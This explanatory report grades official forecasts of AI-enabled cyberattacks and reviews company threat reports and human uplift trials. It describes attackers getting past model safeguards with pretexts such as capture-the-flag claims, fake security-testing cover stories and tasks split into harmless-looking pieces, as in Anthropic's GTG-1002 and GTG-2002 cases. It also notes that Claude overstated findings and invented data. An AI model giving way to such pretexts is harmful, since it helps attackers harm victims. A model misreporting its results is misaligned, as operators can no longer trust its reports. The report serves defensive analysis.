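Without giving probabilities, the NCSC also said that attackers of every kind were already using AI and that the threat up to 2025 would come from better versions of existing methods. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" in the press release.

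The first of these judgements would be hard to get wrong, even though it sounds the boldest. It gives no size for the increase, so a rise of 1% would satisfy it as well as a doubling would. The deadlines also vary. Two years from publication is January 2026, but other judgements run "to 2025", and one paragraph covers only the next eighteen months.

### Expected uplift by attacker and activity

The NCSC divided attackers into three groups and estimated how much AI would help each group with five activities. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, were minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift, so "uplift" with no adjective means more than "moderate uplift".

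| Activity | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
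| Moving through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Seven of the fifteen entries are "uplift" or higher, and only four are minimal or none. The highest entry is for novices who use AI for phishing and similar deception. It is qualified with "from a low base", which matters because a novice can improve a great deal and still be less dangerous than a professional.

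The last row covers the analysis of stolen data, which the model tests of the time mostly ignored. Analysts expected AI to summarise this data quickly and so help attackers pick out the most valuable files. A capture-the-flag challenge ends when the model finds the flag, so success is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone sort through a million stolen emails.

The entries for malware and exploits are the least satisfactory because, for highly capable states, the NCSC gave the probability of uplift but not its size. It thought these states might have enough malware to train a model that could write code to evade security filters.

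For the other two groups, the table conflicts with the accompanying text. The text says that any limited uplift in malware, exploits, vulnerability research and movement through networks is highly likely to go only to attackers who are already capable. But the table shows novices getting more help with malware and exploits than organised criminals do. The analysts may have meant that AI would help novices use existing tools but not develop new ones, though they did not explain this.

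### Training data and the assumption of no breakthrough

The NCSC expected states to benefit most because it thought that training on high-quality data would remain crucial to using AI effectively in attacks. Few groups outside well-resourced states have large collections of working exploits, or experts who can train a model on them. The NCSC also expected attackers to train better models on the data they stole, then use those models to steal more.

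They acknowledged that these advantages might matter less as better models spread. Attackers already had little need to build their own models for simple work, such as writing phishing messages aimed at one person, because public models could do it.

The whole forecast also assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. The NCSC said that it should keep this assumption under review, since a breakthrough could have significant implications for malware and the development of zero-day exploits. The probabilities are therefore conditional, and the overall chance of an event also depends on how likely a breakthrough is:

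P(event) = P(event | no breakthrough) × P(no breakthrough) + P(event | breakthrough) × P(breakthrough)

Suppose advanced uses have a 30% chance of appearing without a breakthrough and a 90% chance with one, and a breakthrough has a 10% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 27% + 9% = 36%, slightly above the range for "unlikely". The NCSC did not estimate the chance of a breakthrough, so a company could not work out the overall risk it faced.

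Another difficulty was that the NCSC defined transformative AI by its impact on society, giving artificial general intelligence as an example. A model could become very good at writing exploits without meeting that definition, so the forecast about exploits could fail even though the assumption held.

### Other official assessments

Other public bodies also expected AI to help most with deception. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) published *How is AI changing the cyber threat landscape?* on 23 April 2024. heise online covered it under a headline about phishing attacks of "unprecedented quality", but described the agency as not alarmed. The BSI considered tools already available to attackers and the near future, but did not say how far ahead it was looking.

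Government agencies agreed less about how much AI would help a beginner write malware. Europol, the EU's police agency, took the most worried view. Otto Schmidt's *The criminal use of ChatGPT* (2023) reproduces its March 2023 announcement, which calls ChatGPT "an invaluable resource to produce malicious code" for a criminal with little technical knowledge. Europol was describing the present and gave no forecast period. According to eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*, Europol had held expert workshops to test how the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT responded to potentially criminal requests. Such workshops can show what the chatbot will provide but not whether a beginner can turn it into a working attack, which the forum users Sophos studied later that year often could not do.

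The UK government's *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, published in October 2023, was closer to the NCSC's view. It predicted that generative AI would amplify existing risks more than it created new ones, and that criminals were less likely to succeed in using it for novel malware. It described experiments in using AI to find vulnerabilities and evade detection as much less mature than its use in phishing, and said AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025.

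But they also judged that AI would almost certainly let less sophisticated attackers carry out "previously unattainable attacks". Three months later, the NCSC expected AI to help novices mostly with getting access and gathering information, and not at all with moving through a network.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio et al., 2024), published in May 2024, reviewed evidence and made no dated forecast. It said that general-purpose AI could raise individuals' hacking skills and help attackers scale up social engineering. It found no substantial evidence yet that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks in a way that would tip the balance towards attackers. This finding is close to the NCSC's position on exploits, but it rests on a lack of evidence, so new tests could overturn it.

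The forecasts differed most on whether to expect surprises. Claudia Plattner, the BSI's president, told heise online that her agency's assessment assumed no significant breakthroughs in the near future, especially in language models. The NCSC had made a similar assumption. The UK government paper of October 2023 instead warned of "significant potential for technological surprise", noting that progress since 2020 had greatly outpaced experts' expectations and was unlikely to slow before 2025. Allowing for surprise was the better starting point, because a breakthrough was the development most likely to change the forecasts' conclusions.

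### The new forecast of May 2025

The NCSC published its next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. It repeated that AI would improve existing methods more than it created new ones, and that only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in the near term, but it changed its view of which use mattered most.

In January 2024 the analysts had put social engineering first and expected vulnerability research and exploit writing to continue to rely on human expertise. Fifteen months later they thought it highly likely that the most significant development would come from AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit writing. Attackers were almost certainly already using AI to improve that work. By 2027, the NCSC expected:

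- AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, and further shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use, which was already down to days.
- AI would highly likely improve the discovery and use of zero-days by skilled attackers who could adapt a model or build their own.
- A gap would almost certainly open between systems that kept up with AI-enabled threats and a large number that did not.
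- Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish, were unlikely. Skilled attackers would have to stay involved.

The NCSC had also changed its view of how attackers would get better tools. It now expected most groups to use or repurpose commercial and open models, and thought skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on available models to offer AI-enabled hacking tools as a service. It still considered good training data necessary for the most advanced work, but its assessment no longer centred on data.

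The NCSC also dropped its assumption of no breakthrough. It now wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which on its own scale means a probability of 55–75%. This made the new forecast more useful, though the NCSC did not specify what the surprise might be.

### Grading the forecast of January 2024

In April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two British ministers wrote to business leaders. In their letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) said that the most serious attacks had long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that this was now changing. In November, the NCSC published its annual review and its chief executive, Richard Horne, gave a speech. The Straits Times covered both in *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Most of the original forecast can be checked against these statements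 and the 2025 assessment.

| Forecast of January 2024 | Later evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The threat comes from better versions of existing methods | Horne said in November 2026 that AI had not invented new ways to attack | Came true |
| AI improves reconnaissance and social engineering | In May 2025 the NCSC judged that attackers were almost certainly using it for both | Came true, by the NCSC's own later judgement |
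| AI speeds up the analysis of stolen data | The same assessment made the same judgement about processing stolen data | Use came true; nobody has measured the extra harm |
| Criminals sell improved AI tools | Trend Micro found criminal chatbots on sale, but little sign that they were better than ordinary ones | Partly true |
| Finding flaws and writing exploits continue to rely on human experts | By April 2026 ministers were warning that models could do both | Mostly held for the two years, then failed quickly |
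| Only well-resourced attackers achieve sophisticated uses | The NCSC repeated this in May 2025; ministers described a shift in 2026 | Probably held for the two years; weaker since |
| AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Counts of incidents do not identify the cause | Cannot be checked |
| Novices' use of AI adds to ransomware | No public count separates these attacks | Cannot be checked |

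The grades in the first three rows depend heavily on the NCSC's own assessments. The NCSC has intelligence that outsiders lack, but it is also judging its own forecasts. Even its statements about present use of AI are probability judgements, and it did not publish the cases behind them.

The claim in the fourth row was doubtful from the start. In January 2024 the NCSC cited National Crime Agency analysis that criminals had begun to develop generative AI and sell it as a service. By then WormGPT had closed, and Trend Micro had found no proof that four of its advertised competitors worked. A market did develop, as predicted, but it is harder to establish whether the products improved anyone's attacks.

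### The developments that came early

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, about three months after the NCSC's two-year forecast ended, so strictly it was not a miss. Within the forecast period, the best public counterexample on vulnerability research was Big Sleep, the Google agent that found an exploitable flaw in SQLite in October 2024. Google was using it defensively, so even this case doesn't show that attackers had achieved advanced uses before 2025.

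The timing looks worse for the forecast of May 2025, in which the NCSC expected better discovery of zero-days by 2027, mainly for skilled attackers able to adapt a model or build one. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview was finding thousands of unknown flaws from short prompts. Using such a model requires access to it, but not a private collection of exploits or the staff to train it. The NCSC was right about where the largest gains would come but overestimated the expertise users would need.

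The ministers Kendall and Jarvis wrote that AI's cyber capabilities were accelerating faster than previously expected, and that AISI now estimated that they were doubling every four months instead of every eight. At that rate they would grow by a factor of 8 in a year, instead of about 2.8.

The ministers simplified the finding by writing that "capabilities" were doubling, whereas AISI measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI also wrote that it was unclear whether the newest models represented a new, faster trend. But Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, judged in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury that current frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at greater speed and lower cost.

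One part of the 2025 forecast is already in doubt. The NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks unlikely (25–35%) by 2027. In spring 2026, models completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, but the network had no active defences. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's live systems without a person directing the attack. This is stronger evidence because the target was a real company, although the attack happened during a test and no criminal or state was responsible. The NCSC reasonably allowed for such attacks, but in hindsight its probability looks too low.

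The October 2023 prediction about automated hacking seems to have been correct up to its deadline, since no public case from before 2025 contradicts it. Bengio and his co-authors fairly described the evidence available in May 2024, but results from 2026 have made their finding on automation out of date. Europol's claim that ChatGPT was invaluable to unskilled criminals was premature.

### Why nobody can grade the forecast of more attacks

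The NCSC's strongest prediction is the hardest for outsiders to check. Phishing emails rarely show signs that a model wrote them, and a scan of a company's servers looks much the same whether a person or an AI agent chose the target. Even when AI use is confirmed, the attack might have succeeded without it.

The NCSC said in advance that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate that threat actors have been able to effectively harness AI". This is a poor test because attacks can increase for many other reasons.

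NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* (2024) reported that the agency's incident team had handled 430 incidents in the year to August 2024, up 16% from 371 the year before. The NCSC wrote that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but it also blamed international conflicts for a volatile threat and pointed to Britain's growing dependence on technology. Less than eight months of that year fell after the forecast, and the totals do not show how many of the 59 extra incidents, if any, would not have happened without AI.

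Ransomware is even harder to assess because it accounted for only 20 of the 430 incidents. A 10% increase caused by AI would add two cases, while chance alone could easily change the count by four or five from one year to the next. The NCSC's figures also cover only the incidents that reach it, not all attacks.

In April 2026, however, Horne said that the NCSC was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The rate had stayed fairly steady since October 2025, but most of the incidents now came from hostile states rather than criminals. By the NCSC's test, a steady rate would suggest that attackers had gained little from AI. That conclusion would be as weak as the opposite one, because better defences or a fall in ordinary crime could have hidden a gain.

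The forecast also depends on how much AI helps defenders. In January 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help them offset some of the threat, but said that more work was needed to find out how much. By December 2024 it was predicting that AI's benefits to defence would exceed the uplift to any adversary. In May 2025 it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. These judgements can be consistent, since well-protected organisations may gain more than attackers while others fall behind, a difference that a national average would hide.

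Horne has kept the view that AI improves old methods. Clarke reported in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* that in April 2026 Horne said new models were "not finding new attacks" but exposing more vulnerabilities, and that he did not yet consider AI a national security threat. In November he warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, because attackers could now discover and exploit neglected flaws at far greater scale. "Evolutionary" therefore described the methods accurately but could mislead a reader about the amount of harm, since an old kind of attack can do much more damage when an attacker can repeat it against thousands of companies.

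In the November review, the NCSC also judged it highly likely that a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware would hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, shortened this to "likely", which on the official scale lowers the probability from 80–90% to 55–75%. The NCSC's forecast may be easier to grade than one of a general increase in attacks, because a single well-documented case would confirm it. Disproving it would be harder, because investigators would have to show that none of the malware used against infrastructure had relied on AI.

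## What OpenAI and Microsoft saw attackers do

On 14 February 2024, three weeks after the NCSC's forecast, OpenAI and Microsoft published evidence of how some attackers were already using AI. They had found five state-linked hacking groups using OpenAI's models, mostly for research, translation, help with code and drafts of phishing messages. Both companies concluded that the models had given the groups little that was new. That conclusion was reasonable in early 2024, but by late 2025 Google and Anthropic were reporting attacks in which models did much more.

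### Five groups with OpenAI accounts

Microsoft tracks more than 300 hacking groups and links 160 of them to states. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (Microsoft, 2024) explains that Microsoft's analysts watched computers and accounts they already knew these groups used, then passed their findings to OpenAI. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (OpenAI, 2024), published the same day, says that OpenAI had closed the accounts.

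| Group (Microsoft's name) | Linked to | Main uses of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Research on satellite communications and radar; basic scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts and think tanks to target; phishing drafts; explanations of published flaws; basic scripts |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Phishing emails; code for apps and websites; ways for malware to avoid detection |
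| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools; fixing and writing scripts; text probably meant for phishing |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers; research on intelligence agencies; fixing code; ways to hide programs on a computer |

Much of this was routine office work for a spy agency. Microsoft compared some of Salmon Typhoon's questions to the use of a search engine, and one flaw that Emerald Sleet asked about had been publicly known since 2022.

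Microsoft's account includes some requests more directly related to breaking into systems. Charcoal Typhoon asked about commands for getting deeper into a system, a request that OpenAI left out of its shorter list. Crimson Sandstorm asked how to disable antivirus software. Neither company said whether the answers worked. Salmon Typhoon also asked for code that might have been malicious, and the model refused.

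### The exact conclusions

OpenAI wrote that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". The line under the post's headline presents this as something the findings showed, but in the body OpenAI attributes it to earlier tests of GPT-4 by outside experts and says only that the five groups' activities were consistent with it. The GPT-4 system card had described such tests but reported no success rates or control group. The February disclosure therefore added observations of real attackers but no new measurement of uplift.

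Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had not yet observed "particularly novel or unique AI-enabled attack or abuse techniques", and that their research had not identified "significant attacks" using the models they monitored closely. Neither claim rules out attacks that used AI, such as a small phishing campaign with emails written by GPT-4.

### The limits of account records

Unlike laboratory tests, account records show what real attackers ask a model for, but they rarely show what happened next. A request for a phishing email doesn't show whether the group sent it, whether anyone fell for it, or whether the group could have written one just as good without help. The records therefore can't be used to estimate uplift, which requires comparing what attackers achieve with and without a model.

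They also cover only the users a company catches. Microsoft started from infrastructure it already knew, so it would have missed a group that had hidden its tracks better. It called the five cases "a sample", and neither company said how many accounts or messages it had examined. The companies also could not see attackers who ran an open model on their own machines, which a group has good reason to do if it wants to keep its work secret.

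Both companies had an interest in the result. OpenAI was selling access to the models it described as limited, and its partner Microsoft used its own post to promote the security product Copilot for Security. But neither gained much from admitting that hostile states were among OpenAI's users.

The absence of novel attacks was still informative, because these groups had the money, skill and motive to use any large advantage. Suppose all five were getting substantial help with break-ins, and the records had a 30% chance of revealing it for each group. If the chances are independent, the probability that the records would reveal none of it is (1 − 0.3)^5, or about 17%. With a 50% chance for each group, it falls to about 3%. The 30% and 50% figures are invented, but they show that five unremarkable cases are moderate evidence against widespread, substantial help to state hackers. The cases provide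 very little evidence about beginners, who were not in the sample.

### Google's reports of 2025

Google's first large study of Gemini's misuse gave similar results. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reported in January 2025 that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini but failed to find novel techniques or vulnerabilities with it. They mainly used it for common tasks such as reconnaissance, vulnerability research and writing content, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research and content* (2025). The February 2024 findings are therefore less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI's service, although Google's study had the same blind spots.

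By November, Google had begun to see malware that sends requests to a language model while it runs (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2025). Security companies had demonstrated the idea in 2023. The most important example was PROMPTSTEAL, which Russia's APT28 used against Ukraine. APT28 is the group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. It had earlier asked OpenAI's models for help with basic scripts, and by June 2025 it was using malware that got its commands from a model.

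PROMPTSTEAL used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through a service run by Hugging Face, so its queries would not have appeared in OpenAI's or Gemini's records. Google said it was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. But the new technique didn't necessarily give the attackers much uplift, because the model wrote commands for collecting system information and copying documents, and a programmer could have put those commands in the malware from the start.

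Other examples in the report were less mature. PROMPTFLUX, which used Gemini to rewrite its own code to avoid antivirus software, was still in development and could not compromise a device. Google also found that attackers could use pretexts to get past Gemini's refusals. One attacker linked to China got help with exploitation by claiming to be in a capture-the-flag contest. An Iranian group accidentally revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key by pasting in a script that contained them, which helped Google disrupt its campaign.

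### Extortion with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands on a computer, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation, which Anthropic tracked as GTG-2002, may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies.

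The criminal gave Claude Code a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. Anthropic called the model both a "technical consultant and active operator". It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped during live break-ins, and sorted the stolen data. It also studied victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

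The model took part in nearly every stage of this attack, whereas the groups in the 2024 disclosure had mostly asked questions. The main gain seems to have been scale, since Anthropic thought one person could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. Anthropic did not establish what the attacker could have done without the model, or say how many victims paid.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also reports that another criminal, with only basic coding ability, had been selling AI-generated ransomware. In 2023, Sophos had found unskilled forum users struggling to get working malware out of a chatbot.

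### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, described an operation the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic named the attackers GTG-1002 and had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in "a handful" of cases.

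Human operators chose the targets and built a system around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Copies of Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploit code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. The operators decided when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to keep. Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

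Anthropic attributed 80–90% of the tactical work to Claude. It based this figure on the number, speed and pattern of requests but did not define a unit of work, so the figure is hard to interpret. In one sequence in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, the human share of that sequence would be between about 1% and 14%.

A tool can also do a large share of the work without providing a large uplift. An ordinary port scanner does almost all the work of a scan, but an attacker gains little by switching from one scanner to another. Estimating the uplift would require knowing how many of the 30 organisations the same people could have broken into without Claude, and how long it would have taken them. A well-funded state group might have managed the same break-ins with more staff.

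The model also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Its output included passwords that did not work and public information presented as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In 2023, OpenAI had blamed hallucination for GPT-4's weaknesses. The problem persisted, but some of the attacks now succeeded despite it.

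The attackers relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available hacking tools, and the code they wrote themselves mostly connected those tools to Claude. Rohlf had argued in 2024 that GPT-4 agents only joined up things that already existed, and GTG-1002 fits that description well. It also shows that doing so can be valuable, because linking the stages of an attack used to take skilled people's time.

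### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders could check little of the November report because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as server addresses, that would have let other companies look for the same attackers. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its public summary, which had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. It should have said thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake exaggerated the speed by a factor of hundreds but did not affect the claim about the model's share of the work.

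Anthropic's interests were mixed. The report makes a case for buying AI for defence, which Anthropic sells, and for its safety work. But it discloses that attackers got past Claude's safeguards and broke into real organisations, which is awkward for a company that promotes its models as safe.

A user on X made a similar complaint about verification the following year, saying of Anthropic's September 2026 report that the company was making more claims "that cannot be verified" (The National, 2026). A social media post is weak evidence, and the complaint fits the 2025 report better than the 2026 one, which includes technical traces for several groups. Microsoft had also independently described one of the 2026 report's methods two months before the report came out.

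### The reports of 2026

The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. The May edition reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and criminals planned to use it against many targets at once.

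Google inferred that the criminals had used AI because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It was highly confident of this but did not think the model was Gemini. The exploit worked only for someone who already had a valid password. Google thought that finding the exploit early might have prevented its use, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that the criminals' own errors had probably interfered. The case is good evidence that AI helped attackers find and exploit a new flaw, but not that any damage resulted.

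Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). This figure covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and banned, so it doesn't measure how common such use is among attackers in general. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised AI agents rather than for their technical skill.

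Its next report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out parts of the attack or coordinated them:

- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations. When security products detected its malware, AI agents changed and rebuilt it until they no longer did.
- Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.
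- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran agents that searched for flaws around the clock. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.
- A lone French-speaking hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw to break into at least four websites.

The cases are better evidence that small teams can now do the work of large ones than that complete beginners can. One of the undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. The cases therefore only partly support Anthropic, which headed one part of its analysis "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and CyberScoop, which reported that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals.

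Anthropic defined uplift in this report as gains in speed, scale and depth, but it did not compare the attackers with similar groups working without AI. It also said its cases were not typical misuse, because it had picked the most notable and novel ones. Microsoft said it had chosen its 2024 cases to represent the methods that defenders most needed to track. The two sets of cases therefore differ partly because the companies chose them differently, and partly because attackers changed what they did.

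Stolen access keys created another gap in the records. For a month, the hacktivist used only other customers' keys, so the activity appeared under those customers' names. A company that looks for known attackers' accounts, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in 2024, could easily miss someone who works this way.

### Which parts of the conclusion survive

Microsoft said it had seen no novel techniques and no significant attacks. In 2025 that stopped being true of the wider threat, because PROMPTSTEAL was a new technique and the extortion and espionage campaigns were significant. The claims still hold for what the companies had seen by February 2024, since none of these later reports describes an earlier attack that would contradict them.

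OpenAI's phrase "limited, incremental" was about GPT-4. The Anthropic cases make it a poor description of what attackers can get from AI now, but they involved much newer models, so they don't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-4.

Microsoft's remark that attackers were using AI as "another productivity tool" has held up better. In May 2026, Google still found that attackers used models most often for research and troubleshooting, as other users do. Even the campaigns Anthropic described depended heavily on stolen passwords and existing tools. But the productivity gains had grown from faster translation and scripting in 2024 to one criminal being able to threaten 17 organisations in a month by August 2025.

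## Trials with human participants

Account records and capture-the-flag tests can't measure how much a model helps a person attack computers, so some researchers ran uplift trials. Meta published one in July 2024, and RAND, an American research organisation, ran a larger one in 2025 and 2026. In both trials novices did somewhat better with a chatbot, but neither trial had enough participants to rule out chance. RAND then gave its challenges to coding agents, which solved all of them.

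### Meta's trial of Llama 3

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, tested whether Llama 3 405B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family, helped Meta employees break into practice machines. Of 141 volunteers, 62 finished the trial. Half of those who finished were offensive security experts, based on their self-reported experience. Wan and colleagues called the other 31 novices, but they all had technical backgrounds and knew how to use a Linux terminal.

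Each person spent one hour attacking a machine, using a search engine and the usual hacking tools but no language model. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour attacking a different machine, this time with Llama 3 as well. The two machines were easy ones from Hack The Box, and a random half of each group got them in the opposite order.

Participants aimed to take full control of the machine in four phases: finding which services were running, identifying a weakness, using it to run commands, and gaining administrator rights. They timed themselves, and a reviewer checked their claims against the record of what they had typed.

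Llama 3 ran in a chat window without moderation and had no connection to the machines, so participants copied text back and forth. Nobody told them how much to use the model.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with the model, compared with the first hour | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per comparable phase | 9 minutes 12 seconds | 1 minute 44 seconds |
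| p-value for the difference between the two hours | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| People who said the model reduced their mental effort | 22 of 31 | 13 of 31 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. For novices it was about one in three. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05, so neither difference qualified.

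The novices could have completed 124 phases in each hour, four each. They completed about 26% without the model and 31% with it, and no novice gained administrator rights in either hour. The nine-minute saving covers only people who reached the same phase in both hours. Since novices completed only about one phase an hour each, the saving probably comes mostly from the early phases, which Wan and colleagues thought would not have taken novices much longer without help.

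Novices liked the model more than experts did. Most novices felt they learned faster with it, and they reported lower mental effort, which was the survey's only statistically significant benefit. But participants who felt the model had helped them were barely more likely than the others to have saved time.

### The fixed order and the short sessions

Everyone used the model in the second hour, so the trial measured two effects at once:

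Observed difference = effect of the model + effect of going second

Participants could do better on their second machine because they had just practised on another, or worse because some sessions ran late and people had meetings to attend. Swapping the machines accounted for any difference in difficulty between them, but not for these effects of order.

Wan and colleagues could have had half the participants use the model first. For that half, the effect of going second would count against the model, so averaging the two halves would cancel it out. Suppose the model adds 0.1 phases per person and practice adds 0.2. Meta's order would show a gain of 0.3, the reverse order would show a loss of 0.1, and the average would be 0.1, which is the model's actual effect. This works only if people don't carry over techniques they learned from the model in the first hour. Giving the model to only one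 of two separate groups avoids that problem but requires more participants.

The sessions had other problems. One participant would normally have interrupted the model's long answers but let it finish them for the observers' benefit. An outage forced seven experts to do the second hour on a later day. One hour was too short for any novice to finish, so the trial can't show whether the model would have helped novices complete an attack.

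The statistical test may have made a real effect harder to detect. Wan and colleagues used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups complete each phase. The standard version is designed for groups made up of different people, but here the same people supplied both sets of results. A test that compared each person's two sets of results might have detected a smaller difference.

Wan and colleagues disclosed most of these weaknesses. They wrote that the trial could detect only large effects because success rates varied so much and so many other factors could have affected the results. In the appendix, they wrote that nobody can soundly conclude whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or bias. The appendix is a better guide to the trial's findings than the main text, where they more confidently call the uplift "negligible" for both groups.

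Meta had an interest in finding little risk, because it was about to give away the model it was assessing. But it published its method in enough detail for outsiders to find the flaws, which OpenAI had not done for its cyber tests of GPT-4.

### Earlier trials with defenders

No earlier published trial seems to have compared attackers with and without a language model. The student teams in New York University's November 2023 contest all used one, so Shao and colleagues had no comparison group. Wan and colleagues cited a report of one penetration test with ChatGPT and said their own work went further because it measured uplift across many volunteers.

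Microsoft had already run randomised trials on defenders. *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment Gains you can get with Copilot* describes a trial in which the company gave its security assistant to a random selection of 147 experienced security professionals and compared them with the rest. Microsoft (2024) dated this trial to December 2023 and January 2024, and also tested people with basic IT skills but no security expertise.

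*Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, by Edelman, Bono and colleagues, reported large improvements in speed and accuracy on tasks that included summarising an incident, analysing a script and writing a report. Microsoft was testing its own product, and the tasks were mostly reading and writing, which language models do well. But the result shows that a trial in this period could detect gains from AI on tasks that suited the technology. It also supports OpenAI's guess in the GPT-4 system card that models would speed up supporting work such as reading logs, which Meta's four phases hardly tested.

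### RAND's randomised trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) reported on 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had access to AI. Each person was in only one group, so the order of the sessions could not distort the comparison as it had at Meta.

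Participants attempted challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The challenges included three attack chains that each simulated a complete operation. Participants had up to eight hours. The models, used as chatbots, were much stronger than Llama 3 405B and included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

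| | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the share who completed the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Aguirre and colleagues found that the gains in completing the chains were generally not statistically significant. The differences in speed were not significant either.

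Nearly everyone failed to finish the two harder chains, with or without AI. The two groups' completion rates therefore had to be close, even if the model helped its users get much further along the chain. Only the easiest of the three chains could provide much evidence about whether AI helps people complete an attack.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues called this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Novices in Meta's trial had likewise reported less mental effort. Aguirre and colleagues advised companies to prepare for more persistent attackers, because an attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed.

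The speed figures are harder to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would make the AI group look slower, and the true gain in speed would be larger than 2.2 times.

The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a question refused, and 40% of those people, about 16 in all, needed three or more follow-up messages, which slowed them down. Meta had avoided this problem by using a model without moderation. RAND's trial is better evidence than Meta's of what an ordinary customer could get from a commercial chatbot, but it may understate the help available to someone who knows how to avoid refusals.

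### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

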